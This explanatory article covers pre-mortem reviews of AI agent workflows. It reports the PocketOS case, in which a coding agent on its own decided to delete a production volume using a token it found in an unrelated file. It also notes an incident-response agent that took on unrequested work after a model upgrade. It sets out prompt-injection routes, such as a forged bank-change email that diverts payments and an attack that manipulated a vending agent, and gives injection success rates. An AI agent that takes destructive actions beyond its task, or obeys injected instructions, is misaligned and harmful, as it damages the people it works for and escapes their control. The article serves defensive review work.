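# Pre-mortems for AI agent workflows: reviewing what an agent reads, what it changes and whose credentials it uses before an incident

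## What an incident review asks, and why to ask it before the incident

A pre-mortem for an AI agent workflow is a review held before anything has gone wrong. The team supposes that its agent has caused a serious failure and works back to the causes. It asks the questions an incident investigator would ask: what the agent read, what it could change and whose credentials it used. The method combines older practices from project planning and software operations. It is not a recognised standard, and no controlled trial of it under this name appears to exist.

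An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, with effects outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Agents* defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a search, a database query, a payment or a file deletion. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and the environment where its commands run. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes it as scaffolding around the model. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, tools and instructions, while Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* lists a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and adds that a well-trained model can still fail because of a fault in any of the other layers.

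### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date that the AI Incident Database gives, a coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers try out changes away from live customers. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a credential mismatch. (A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system.)

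Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and then looked for a token that would let it do so. Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* reports Crane's account that the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task, and that PocketOS had created this token only to add and remove web domains. The token's scope, the set of actions and resources that a credential permits, also included deleting volumes. The agent made one call to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, and the whole thing took about nine seconds. The deleted volume held the live production database and its backups.

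Most of this comes from Crane, an interested party, who posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the next day, angry and still without his data. Railway has confirmed the core of it. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He disagrees with Crane about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. He says it did, but that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. When Tom's Hardware (2026) followed up in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The explanation of why the agent acted therefore rests on Crane's reading and on a "confession" the model wrote when he asked for one, which is weak evidence.

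Some early coverage is also out of date. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. That looked right for a weekend, because Crane had fallen back on a three-month-old copy. Railway then recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware. Railway keeps disaster backups off site, and the deletion had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that customers now had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the API, as they already did in its web dashboard.

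### Six questions, asked a day early

An investigator arriving on the Saturday would have wanted to know:

1. What did the agent read?
2. What could it change?
3. Under whose credentials did it act?
4. What did it do when it was unsure?
5. What record exists of what it did?
6. Who could have stopped it, and who answers for it?

Nothing on the list requires a deletion to have happened. Suppose that somebody at PocketOS had sat down with it on Thursday 23 April.

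The agent could open files on the developer's machine that were unrelated to its work, so a search of that machine for stored tokens would have turned up the one it later used. Some people on social media accused Crane of giving the agent too much access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes his reply: "Didn't give it access, it found it." His reply is understandable, but a reviewer would count the token as access either way, because an agent that can open a file containing a key can use that key.

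The token's permissions were harder to determine. It had the widest scope that Railway issues, covering everything in the account, but Crane did not know this, and Railway had not warned him when he created it. An hour of testing the token on an empty project would have shown its scope and whether a deleted volume could be recovered.

Reading about Railway would have been less reliable than testing it. In an earlier post, Abdelwahab had told customers that they had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the announcement's main claim didn't mention that this depended on how they deleted it. In a support thread, Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that the grace period covered only deletions made in the dashboard, and that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. A reviewer who read only the announcement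 would have recorded a grace period that didn't apply to API deletions. Railway's documentation also included the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups", which Crane found too late.

Thursday's reviewer would have struggled most with the question about uncertainty. Nobody could have predicted that this agent would respond to a credential mismatch with a deletion, but the reviewer could have found out what would happen if the agent guessed badly. PocketOS had put safety rules in its project configuration, and the agent's instructions, as it later quoted them, forbade destructive git commands (git is software that tracks versions of code) unless the user asked for them. These rules were text for the model to follow. No system between the model and Railway checked the call against them, so a call based on a bad guess would still reach Railway.

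Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API handled the agent's request just as it would have handled one from an automated deployment job. A log that identifies only the token may therefore not show whether a person, a script or an agent used it. PocketOS could have checked this by having the agent make one harmless call and then looking at the logs.

A review also asks who could have stopped the deletion. No one could have stopped it after the request was sent, because the API required no confirmation. Within ten minutes, Crane had publicly tagged Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on the social network X. More than thirty hours after the deletion, he still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. Yet Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane connecting. By those figures, most of the outage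 was spent reaching the right person. It would have been useful to ask before the incident who at the provider could restore a deleted database and how to reach them on a Saturday.

The six questions can be asked without hindsight, because they aren't specific to databases or Railway and work just as well on an agent that deletes nothing. Suppose an invoice agent reads supplier invoices, matches them to orders and schedules payments, and it has paid a large sum into a stranger's account. Did it take the bank details from an email that anyone could have sent? Could it add a new payee, or only pay existing ones? Was it logged in as the finance manager? When the invoice and the order disagreed, did it pay, wait or ask? Can anyone show which document the payment was based on, and who had the power to recall the money? A finance team can work through these questions before the agent pays its first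 bill, and any it can't answer show where the workflow needs fixing.

### From the postmortem to the pre-mortem

Software companies have asked such questions after failures for years. An incident review, which engineers usually call a postmortem, is a structured account of what happened in a failure, why it happened and what should change. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, describes a postmortem as a written record of the incident, its impact, the response, the causes and the follow-up work. Any data loss is one of Google's common triggers for writing one.

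Google wants its postmortems to be "blameless". The writers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had, and they look for why that information was wrong or incomplete. Google traces the habit to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. In software, John Allspaw made an early case for it in a 2012 post for the online marketplace Etsy (date from Etsy (2016)), later reprinted on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Etsy engineers who had contributed to an accident gave a detailed account of what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they had assumed, and how they understood the order of events. They could do this without fear of punishment, because an engineer who expects a reprimand leaves out the details, and then the company never learns how the accident happened and somebody else repeats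 it.

Allspaw also cites the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who says people have accidents because they believe that what is about to happen is impossible, unconnected with what they are doing, or worth the risk. This fits the PocketOS incident fairly well. Crane kept the token because he thought it was for domain settings, and he told Leib, "I thought we were protected."

After the deletion, Crane blamed Cursor and, more heavily, Railway. Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions. Darren Guccione, a security executive, called the deletion an access control failure in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*. Each explanation has some merit, and a court might one day have to apportion blame. A reviewer who wants to prevent the next deletion doesn't need to decide who was at fault, because the token was in the file and the API had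 no undo regardless.

An incident review can only happen after an incident. Gary Klein, who studies how people make decisions, adapted it into an exercise that a team can do beforehand, called a pre-mortem. The leader announces that the project has failed and the team has to explain what went wrong, rather than asking what might go wrong as it would in an ordinary planning meeting. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) made the exercise widely known, but the exercise is older than the article. McDermott (2023) remembers Klein opening a project about twenty years earlier by describing a future in which it had failed and asking the team for reasons.

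Klein cites a 1989 study of imagined hindsight in support of the pre-mortem, and also argues that it makes people more candid. People hold back their doubts while a plan is being made, especially when colleagues are invested in it. When the leader tells them to assume the project has failed, explaining why becomes their task. Klein describes a project to supply algorithms to military air-campaign planners. A man who had sat silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers had already built a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

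That story also applies to agents, because someone often already knows much of what a reviewer needs to find out. A developer may remember saving a token to get through a busy afternoon, and a support engineer may know which deletions can't be undone. Klein's exercise was built for projects of every kind, so it doesn't specify where to look. A pre-mortem for an agent workflow adds the questions from an incident review and the parts to inspect from guidance that AI companies have published on their own agents. A team can hold one for an agent already in service or one about to start.

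### Why agents need it more than scripts do

Companies let software delete things long before they had agents. Agents differ partly because a reviewer can learn less by reading their instructions. A deployment script runs the steps its author wrote, and anyone can read them beforehand. An agent chooses its steps as it works, based on what Abdelwahab calls an interpretation of the task, and that interpretation can drift. PocketOS could have approved every word of Friday's assignment without seeing any mention of a deletion. A reviewer can still check in advance what the agent is able to do, so the list opens with three questions about access and has none about the plan.

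Speed also matters, because a supervisor watching the screen would have had nine seconds to understand the command and step in. Abdelwahab claims that a human who notices a mistake stops and gets help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes matters worse. He offers no measurements, and he works for the company whose API carried out the deletion, so he has some reason to emphasize the agent's role. People wipe production systems too, and his earlier post on undoing deletions was addressed to engineers who had done so. Agents and people probably differ only in degree here, and the difference will vary with the model and the harness.

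Even a difference of degree can cause problems for systems that rely on people hesitating. Railway's dashboard asked people to confirm before they deleted a project and gave them two days to change their minds. Its API did neither for volumes, on the assumption that whoever wrote a program to call it had already thought the deletion through. "Every tool we've built is for a human in the loop," Crane told Leib. A team reviewing an agent has to find where the team's own safety depends on someone pausing, and check whether anything will make the agent pause there.

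## Running the review: from an imagined failure to its causes

The pre-mortem meeting itself is short. *Premortem*, a guide from the American research organisation MITRE, calls for a session of at least 60 minutes with six or more people, plus 20 minutes of preparation. A pre-mortem for an agent needs far more preparation, because someone has to find out what the agent can do before anyone can usefully explain how it failed. After the meeting, someone has to fix the causes the group identified and check that the fixes work.

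### The invoice agent and its failure

Suppose the invoice agent works for the finance department of a mid-sized wholesaler. Suppliers email their invoices to a shared mailbox. The agent opens each message, looks up the purchase order in the accounting system, compares quantities and prices, and schedules a payment. It can also edit supplier records, because contact names and addresses change and the clerks found updating them tedious. It signs in through an account set up for a trial, and nobody has since checked what it permits. Its instructions tell it to ask a clerk when an invoice doesn't match its order. Payments go out at six each evening, and a person reviews only those above £25,000.

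The review begins with a one-sentence description of an imagined failure: "Last Thursday the agent paid three of our packaging supplier's invoices a second time, sending a total of £41,600 to a bank account the supplier doesn't own." In this scenario, each payment was below the £25,000 limit.

The sentence gives the sum and the destination but doesn't say who was to blame. If it had been "A fraudster tricked the agent", everyone might have accepted that explanation and never asked why the company paid the same invoices twice. The duplicate payments and the changed account could have separate causes.

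### Eight steps

1. Choose one workflow. "Our AI agents" is too broad to review, while "paying supplier invoices" is about right.
2. Gather the agent's configuration, credentials and recent logs. The reviewers need the instructions the agent actually runs on, its list of tools, what each credential permits, and a few weeks of logs that include runs where it got stuck.
3. State one specific failure as a fact. The leader reads out the sentence about the packaging supplier and doesn't open a debate on whether it could happen.
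4. Have everyone write down causes alone, before any discussion. In Klein's version, as Collins, in *The premortem*, summarises it, the project manager then reads out one cause and the others follow with one each, going round until the lists are empty.
5. Trace each cause to something the agent read, something it could change, a credential, a decision or a missing record. "The AI got confused" isn't yet a cause. Someone has to ask what the agent had in front of it and why no system rejected the payment.
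6. Rate each cause by the harm it could do and how hard that harm would be to undo.
7. Give each fix an owner and a date. The owner should be a person, because a department can't be asked on Friday whether it has finished.
8. Test the fix. Someone emails the agent an old invoice with new bank details, in a test copy of the accounting system, and watches whether a payment leaves.

The rating leaves out probability on purpose. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton (2026), multiplies the scope of the possible damage by its severity. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) bases its ranking on what an agent can affect, which actions it can complete without another decision, and how hard the effects are to reverse. Neither includes likelihood. This suits a pre-mortem because explaining an imagined event tends to make people think it more likely. A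 team can estimate likelihood later from its logs.

The meeting needs the developer who built the agent, whoever administers the accounting system, someone from security, and a manager who can switch the agent off. It also needs the clerk who paid the invoices before the agent took over. She may know that suppliers resend an invoice when payment is late, sometimes under a new number, which would explain the duplicates without any fraud. The Alliance for Decision Education, which publishes a guide to the exercise, warns that leaving out key people creates blind spots, and recommends having one person do nothing but take notes.

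Those notes become a short document that starts with the imagined failure and a list of what the agent can read and change, followed by an entry for each cause. One entry might record that the agent can edit bank details in supplier records, as the administrator confirmed in the test system on Monday, and that it could divert any payment under £25,000. The entry might also record that she will remove the permission by Friday and try the edit again. The document should also name the changes that would prompt another review. OpenAI lists new tools, data access, autonomy and execution environments. A new model should be included too, because Anthropic's own incident-response agent took up an unrequested task when only its model had been upgraded.

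Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who ran pre-mortems in government, worked quietly in a trusted group and kept no record, because a leak to the press or Congress could have undermined support for the strategy. A company might similarly worry that a list of its weaknesses would surface in a lawsuit. But someone who has to test the fixes from an agent review weeks later can hardly do so without a record. Leaving out who suggested each cause would at least protect the people who spoke up.

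### Sorting the causes

When team members write down causes separately, they end up with an unsorted list, with some causes about the model and others about the mailbox. The framework in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a way to sort them. It was designed for investigating real incidents and draws on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields that trace an accident along a chain of causes.

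System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent, and stay the same wherever it is used. Contextual factors, including the task and the information available, are specific to a particular deployment. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent notices, interprets, decides or acts. They arise from system and contextual factors and occur just before the harm. Ezell and his co-authors use "cognitive" to describe observable behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

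| Factor | What can go wrong | Possible cause of the invoice failure |
|---|---|---|
| **System:** training and feedback data | Poisoned, false, sensitive or missing data; feedback that rewards the wrong goal | Human raters preferred a finished task to a question |
| **System:** learning methods | Training reinforces the wrong behaviour, retains sensitive material or erases useful knowledge | The model learned to recognise duplicates only in familiar invoice layouts |
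| **System:** system prompt | The standing instructions omit something or encourage bad behaviour | "Keep supplier records current", with no exception for bank details |
| **System:** scaffolding, the code around the model | The code malfunctions or checks inputs poorly | A payment request timed out and the harness sent it again |
| **Context:** task definition | Vague or conflicting instructions; tight limits on time or resources | "Pay promptly" conflicted with "query anything odd" |
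| **Context:** tools | Tools are unavailable, faulty, insecure, hard to monitor or more powerful than the task needs | The tool for editing addresses also edits bank details |
| **Context:** information | Information is missing, false, outdated, unclear, sensitive or planted by an attacker | An email announced a new account |
| **Cognitive:** observation | The agent overlooks an input, attends to the wrong one or can't hold enough in memory | It missed the "paid" mark on the earlier invoices |
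| **Cognitive:** understanding | It misreads an input or concludes too much from thin, misleading or wrongly assumed facts | It took a resent invoice for a new one |
| **Cognitive:** decision-making | It mistakes what people want, loses or misorders its goals, or weighs its options badly | It paid when it could have asked |
| **Cognitive:** action execution | It fails to act, acts incorrectly or ignores an error | It scheduled a second payment after an unclear reply |

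Several rows can apply at once. A false email might supply the account number, the agent might mistake it for a routine update, and an editing tool with too much access might save it. Each of these causes suggests a different fix. The finance team can't retrain the model, so the rows about the system prompt, scaffolding, tools and information will be more useful to it than those about training. Ezell and colleagues admit that the categories blur, and advise choosing whichever one leads to a useful fix.

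The team also matches each cause to the evidence that would test it. The emails the agent received are evidence about the context, and the harness logs would show whether the harness sent a payment twice. The agent's actions, timestamps and written reasoning can help test causes in all three categories, though written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. If the wholesaler's logs couldn't distinguish a resent invoice from a repeated request, the team lists the missing record in the document as a separate cause.

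The table has no row for supervision. The framework is partly modelled on an aviation scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The wholesaler's £25,000 limit and its forgotten trial account would fit those levels better than any row of the table, so a team that relies on the table alone could overlook them.

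### Two companies' questions

Anthropic and OpenAI each published lists for reviewing agents within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. Clinton asks four questions. What untrusted content (anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter) does the agent take in? What actions can it take, and on whose behalf? How much harm could follow if it went wrong? What can the company observe, and can it tell the agent's actions from a user's?

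OpenAI's checklist has seven items, written as instructions to a security chief:

- keep an inventory of agents, with each one's accountable owner, purpose, reach and possible actions;
- rank them by potential impact;
- before extending an agent's reach, document credible failures, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval;
- limit access and its duration to what the task requires, with an independent check before sensitive actions;
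- test the safeguards with malicious instructions and inappropriate tool calls;
- review the agent again when it changes;
- make sure that security staff can see what happened, stop unsafe work and investigate.

Clinton's four questions suit one meeting about one agent. For the wholesaler, they lead directly to the mailbox, the supplier records and the trial account. OpenAI's list describes a continuing programme and adds a named owner and a test, which Clinton's questions leave out. Neither list covers what the agent does when its evidence conflicts, and the duplicate payments may well have started with such a conflict. OpenAI comes closer elsewhere in the guide, with an invoice agent that detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised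 it to enter into a contract.

Clinton also claims that if an agent reads no untrusted content, the risk specific to agents is "near zero" and the company should move quickly. This seems to understate the risk, because an agent that reads only its own company's files can still misread them. No one has reported hostile text in the PocketOS case, where a credential mismatch and a token with too much scope were enough for the agent to cause the damage.

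Both companies sell agents, which may have shaped the lists. Clinton says his review aims to find the conditions for approval, "not to produce a verdict". OpenAI's checklist is for deciding which agents are ready for production or wider use. These aims are reasonable for a security department under pressure to approve agents, but reviewers running a pre-mortem should also be able to conclude that the agent shouldn't pay invoices at all, or that it should prepare the payments and leave a clerk to send them.

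### What other methods would find

Threat modelling, which predates AI agents, traces how an attacker could get from an entry point to something valuable. OpenAI adapts it to agents by following the path from content that an outsider could influence to a consequential action, then looking for an independent control that would limit the effect. The wholesaler's path runs from the mailbox to the bank. Threat modelling would probably reveal the false email, but a version that covers only attackers could miss an honest supplier resending an invoice.

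Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the components of a system. The analyst lists the ways each one could fail and works out what would follow. This should catch a payment request that times out and goes through twice. FMEA has more trouble with failures in which every component works correctly. For example, the matching step may find a valid order, the accounting system may accept an edit from a permitted account, and the bank may pay the account it was given.

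*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) explains that systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents caused by unsafe interactions and inadequate control among components that each work as designed. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, identifies the hazards that lead to them, looks for unsafe control actions and writes constraints to prevent those actions. For the command "schedule payment", the analyst asks what happens if the agent fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stops too soon, or carries on too long. Asking about the last case would reveal an agent that keeps paying because it gets no signal that an invoice is settled.

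STPA covers more ground than a pre-mortem, but it takes much longer. Tetteh and colleagues call it tedious, which is why researchers have begun using language models to draft the analysis. Tetteh's team warns that without guardrails, these models can cite a safety standard that doesn't exist or write a constraint too vague to test. A finance team that asks a chatbot for the causes of an imagined failure is likely to get similar errors.

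A pre-mortem is quicker and can bring out what someone in the room already knows, such as the clerk's experience of re-sent invoices, but its coverage depends on who attends and what they think of. For the wholesaler, a pre-mortem followed by a threat model of the path from mailbox to bank would be a sensible amount of work. An agent that could injure someone would justify the full STPA.

### What the experiments found

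Advice on pre-mortems often cites a 30 per cent figure from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Collins, people in the study who treated an event as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it, and the researchers didn't assess how good the reasons were. Klein made a broader claim when he cited the study in Harvard Business Review (2007), writing that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for it by 30 per cent. The Alliance for Decision Education repeats the figure.

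Mitchell and her colleagues also found that certainty affected people's explanations more than whether the event was in the past or the future. When an event was certain, people explained it at greater length and drew more on specific episodes. This supports having the leader state the failure as a fact, but gives less support to elaborately pretending that the meeting is taking place next year.

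Later experiments tested the exercise. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. By Collins's account, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. Klein was testing his own technique, but other work has found an effect in the same direction. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan for changing passwords after a possible security breach. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence didn't differ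 significantly between people who worked alone and people who worked in groups, but the sample was too small to show that a lone developer does as well as a team.

Lowering people's confidence in a plan is useful only if they were overconfident, so the better evidence for an agent review concerns the risks people find. Gallop compared pre-mortems with brainstorming in *How to Catch a Black Swan*. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, spent 45 minutes on a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that the panel judged both creative and plausible, and they were better at finding the surprises that planners had missed in the historical case on which the exercise was based.

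Fewer results come from the field. In one set of timed exercises, army cadets who held pre-mortems committed fewer fouls than cadets who followed a standard military planning review, and their reviews took no longer, but only 52 cadets took part. None of these experiments involved an AI agent.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports the strongest findings against the technique. In three preregistered studies and a pilot, a total of 2,345 participants made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Pre-mortems lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but also made them blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. The participants were individuals thinking about their own forecasts and goals, so the effect may be weaker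 in a team reviewing software. Still, a team could easily blame the model's mistakes in the same way. Tracing each cause to something in the workflow and giving each fix an owner and a date are meant to counter both the blaming of outside causes and the failure to act, but whether they do is untested.

### Where realistic failures come from

Assuming a failure can lead a team to invent causes that aren't real. The £41,600 theft is imaginary, and a group can come up with a dozen versions of it that the accounting system would never allow. The team could then spend a month on far-fetched attacks without noticing that the harness sends payments twice. Miller and Rosenblum describe a related problem in government, where participants could drag out a pre-mortem in a futile effort to minimise every risk.

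A team can rule out some imagined causes by testing them, for example by checking whether the agent's account can edit bank details. The team can also base the imagined failure on a real incident. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. These may be useful as examples, but Cyera sells security products for AI, and a count of cases can't show how often agents fail without a count of the agents that didn't.

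Public collections cover a wider range of incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare several in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and find that their definitions of an incident differ. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor requires actual harm, so a false payment that a clerk stopped would not qualify. The AIAAIC Repository includes events that could have caused harm, provided they became public. A team looking for close calls would do better to start with the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC Repository.

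These collections are more useful for finding failures than for finding their causes. Ezell and colleagues point out that the collections rely on public reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely include an agent's logs or details of its tools. Their example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public account doesn't show whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway.

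So the wholesaler might base its imagined failure on a public case and look for the causes in its own records. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI, though other high-risk industries collect them routinely. The finance department can keep its own list of near misses, starting with the payments its clerks remember stopping.

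## What the agent reads

A read inventory compares what an agent is designed to read, what its permissions allow it to read and what its logs show it has read, and records every mismatch as a finding. The wholesaler's finance department, for example, would probably say that its invoice agent reads invoices and purchase orders. The agent's permissions are likely to cover far more, and its logs may show something different again.

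### Building the inventory

The developer can supply the design list from the agent's instructions and tools. For the permissions, the administrator of each system has to look up what the agent's account can open, folder by folder. Someone then goes through a few weeks of logs. Suppose the wholesaler's comparison comes out like this:

| Source | In the design | Permitted | In the logs | Sensitive | Can a supplier write to it? |
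|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox and attachments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Somewhat | Yes |
| Purchase orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (agreed prices) | No |
| Supplier records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (bank details) | Indirectly, because the agent copies changes from emails |
| Payment history | Yes | Yes | Never | Yes | No |
| Payroll | No | Yes | Never | Very | No |
| Web pages linked from invoices | No | Yes | Eleven times | No | Yes |
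| Notes the agent keeps between tasks | No | Yes | Not recorded | Somewhat | Indirectly, through emails |
| Tool descriptions | No | Yes | Not recorded | No | No, but the software vendor can |
| Error messages | No | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Partly, because they repeat file names and invoice text |
| Messages from the purchasing team's agent | No | Yes | Yes | Somewhat | Indirectly, through whatever that agent reads |

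The agent has never opened the payment history, which would explain how it could pay three invoices twice. It can open payroll, which it doesn't need. The administrator should remove that access, along with access to any folder where someone has left a password or token. The agent also follows links in invoices, which nobody planned for. If the logs had shown it reading something its account can't open, the team would have needed to find out which other credential it was using.

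Three weeks of logs may not include a source that the agent opens once a quarter. Asking the agent isn't a reliable way to find these sources, because a model can misreport what it read. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the harness record each piece of content as it enters the model's context, along with its source, the tool call that produced it and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the content does).

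They would also have the harness label each piece by how far to trust its source and how sensitive it is. A reviewer needs both labels because they show different risks. A leak of the payroll files would hurt every employee, even though no supplier can plant text in them. A supplier's web page contains no secrets, but the supplier controls all the text the agent reads there.

### Sources that reviewers forget

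Before an agent opens any document, the harness loads rule files, descriptions of the available tools and notes from earlier tasks for it to read. The vendor usually writes a tool's description, and an update can change it without anyone at the wholesaler noticing.

Memory is easy to mistake for a trusted source because the agent wrote it. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the page's instructions to memory and later recalled them on other websites, bypassing permission checks. They also say that when software merges old memories, it often keeps a claim but drops the limits on how far anyone should rely on it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

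During long tasks, the agent also reads summaries that the harness substitutes for older parts of the conversation. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept on average 17 per cent of the constraints users had set. An agent told on Monday to leave bank details alone may be working on Wednesday from a summary that omits that instruction.

Many logs repeat text that outsiders typed, such as the username in a failed login, even though logs and error messages also look internal. Shah and Kathrotia cite research showing that manipulated monitoring data can steer agents that run IT operations. When Clinton reviewed Anthropic's incident-response agent, he recorded no untrusted content because the agent read only the company's own logs and chat. That may be right for those logs, but a reviewer should check where the text in each log comes from before trusting it.

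An agent can start receiving requests from other agents without any change of configuration. After its model upgrade, the incident-response agent messaged a coding agent over Slack, unprompted, and asked it to write a fix, which a person reviewed before it went live. Models vary widely in how they treat such messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its latest flagship model, describes a test in which an agent with a browsing task came across a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, followed them 52 per cent of the time. Astra engaged with the board in 27 per cent of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behaviour, so neither figure estimates how often it happens in ordinary use.

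### From an email to a payment

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent will follow them. It works because a model receives its instructions and the content it reads as the same kind of input. Fortune (2025) quotes George Chalhoub of University College London as saying that it "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". The injected text can do damage only if the agent is also able to take consequential actions. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested an automated attacker called GPT-Red on an AI-run vending machine in its office. The attacker got the agent to cut one item's price to $0.50, list an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order.

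In the wholesaler's case, the route starts with an email saying that the packaging supplier has changed banks. The agent opens it and copies the new account number into the supplier's record. A week later, a genuine invoice arrives and matches its order. The sum is below £25,000, so at six o'clock the payment step sends the money to the account number in the supplier's record.

By then the false account number is in the company's own accounting system, and nothing in the record shows that it came from an email. A reviewer who only marked supplier records as internal would miss that an emailed account number can reach the payment step through them. The record needs to include the source of each bank detail, and the payment step needs to block any that arrived by email until a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

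The email could also mislead the agent with an ordinary false statement, such as "We have changed banks", without containing a hidden instruction. A model that resists every injected command could still act on that statement, so a good score on injection tests would give the wholesaler only limited reassurance.

### How often injection succeeds

The published rates have fallen, but they depend heavily on the test. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. An attacker had a 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 2.0 per cent chance within 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chances were 3.1 and 20.0 per cent. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

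OpenAI's card for Astra reports an attack success rate of 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts, with safeguards on, for a set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same set was 27.0 per cent, compared with 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's test. This difference for the same model suggests that the two tests aren't comparable, so these numbers are not a sound basis for ranking Opus 5 against Astra.

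Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can make a model seem safer than it is, and it also tests against attackers that adapt. In 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, 0.56 per cent of attempts on Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 scenarios. Scanning tool results for injected instructions before the model acted on them cut the number of scenarios with a successful attack to 4. Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact system they are attacking.

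A model's resistance to attacks in one setting doesn't carry over to another. Attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45 per cent of the coding attempts but in 29.7 per cent of attempts in a browser test without safeguards. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no browser attack succeeded against either Mythos 5 or Opus 5.

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the attacker as much as on the setting. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13 per cent. PromptArmor, a security company, claims that attacks in its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, succeeded against leading models from every provider in tests based on office work. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

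The wholesaler's mailbox accepts email from anyone, and a fifteenth injection attempt takes an attacker no more effort than the first. A resistant model is worth having, but the team should still plan for an injection that succeeds.

### How harmless permissions combine into a leak

Suppose the invoice agent can read purchase orders and reply to suppliers, so that it can query a wrong quantity. Each permission would pass a review by itself, but together they let a supplier get its competitors' prices by hiding a request for them in an invoice, which the agent answers by email.

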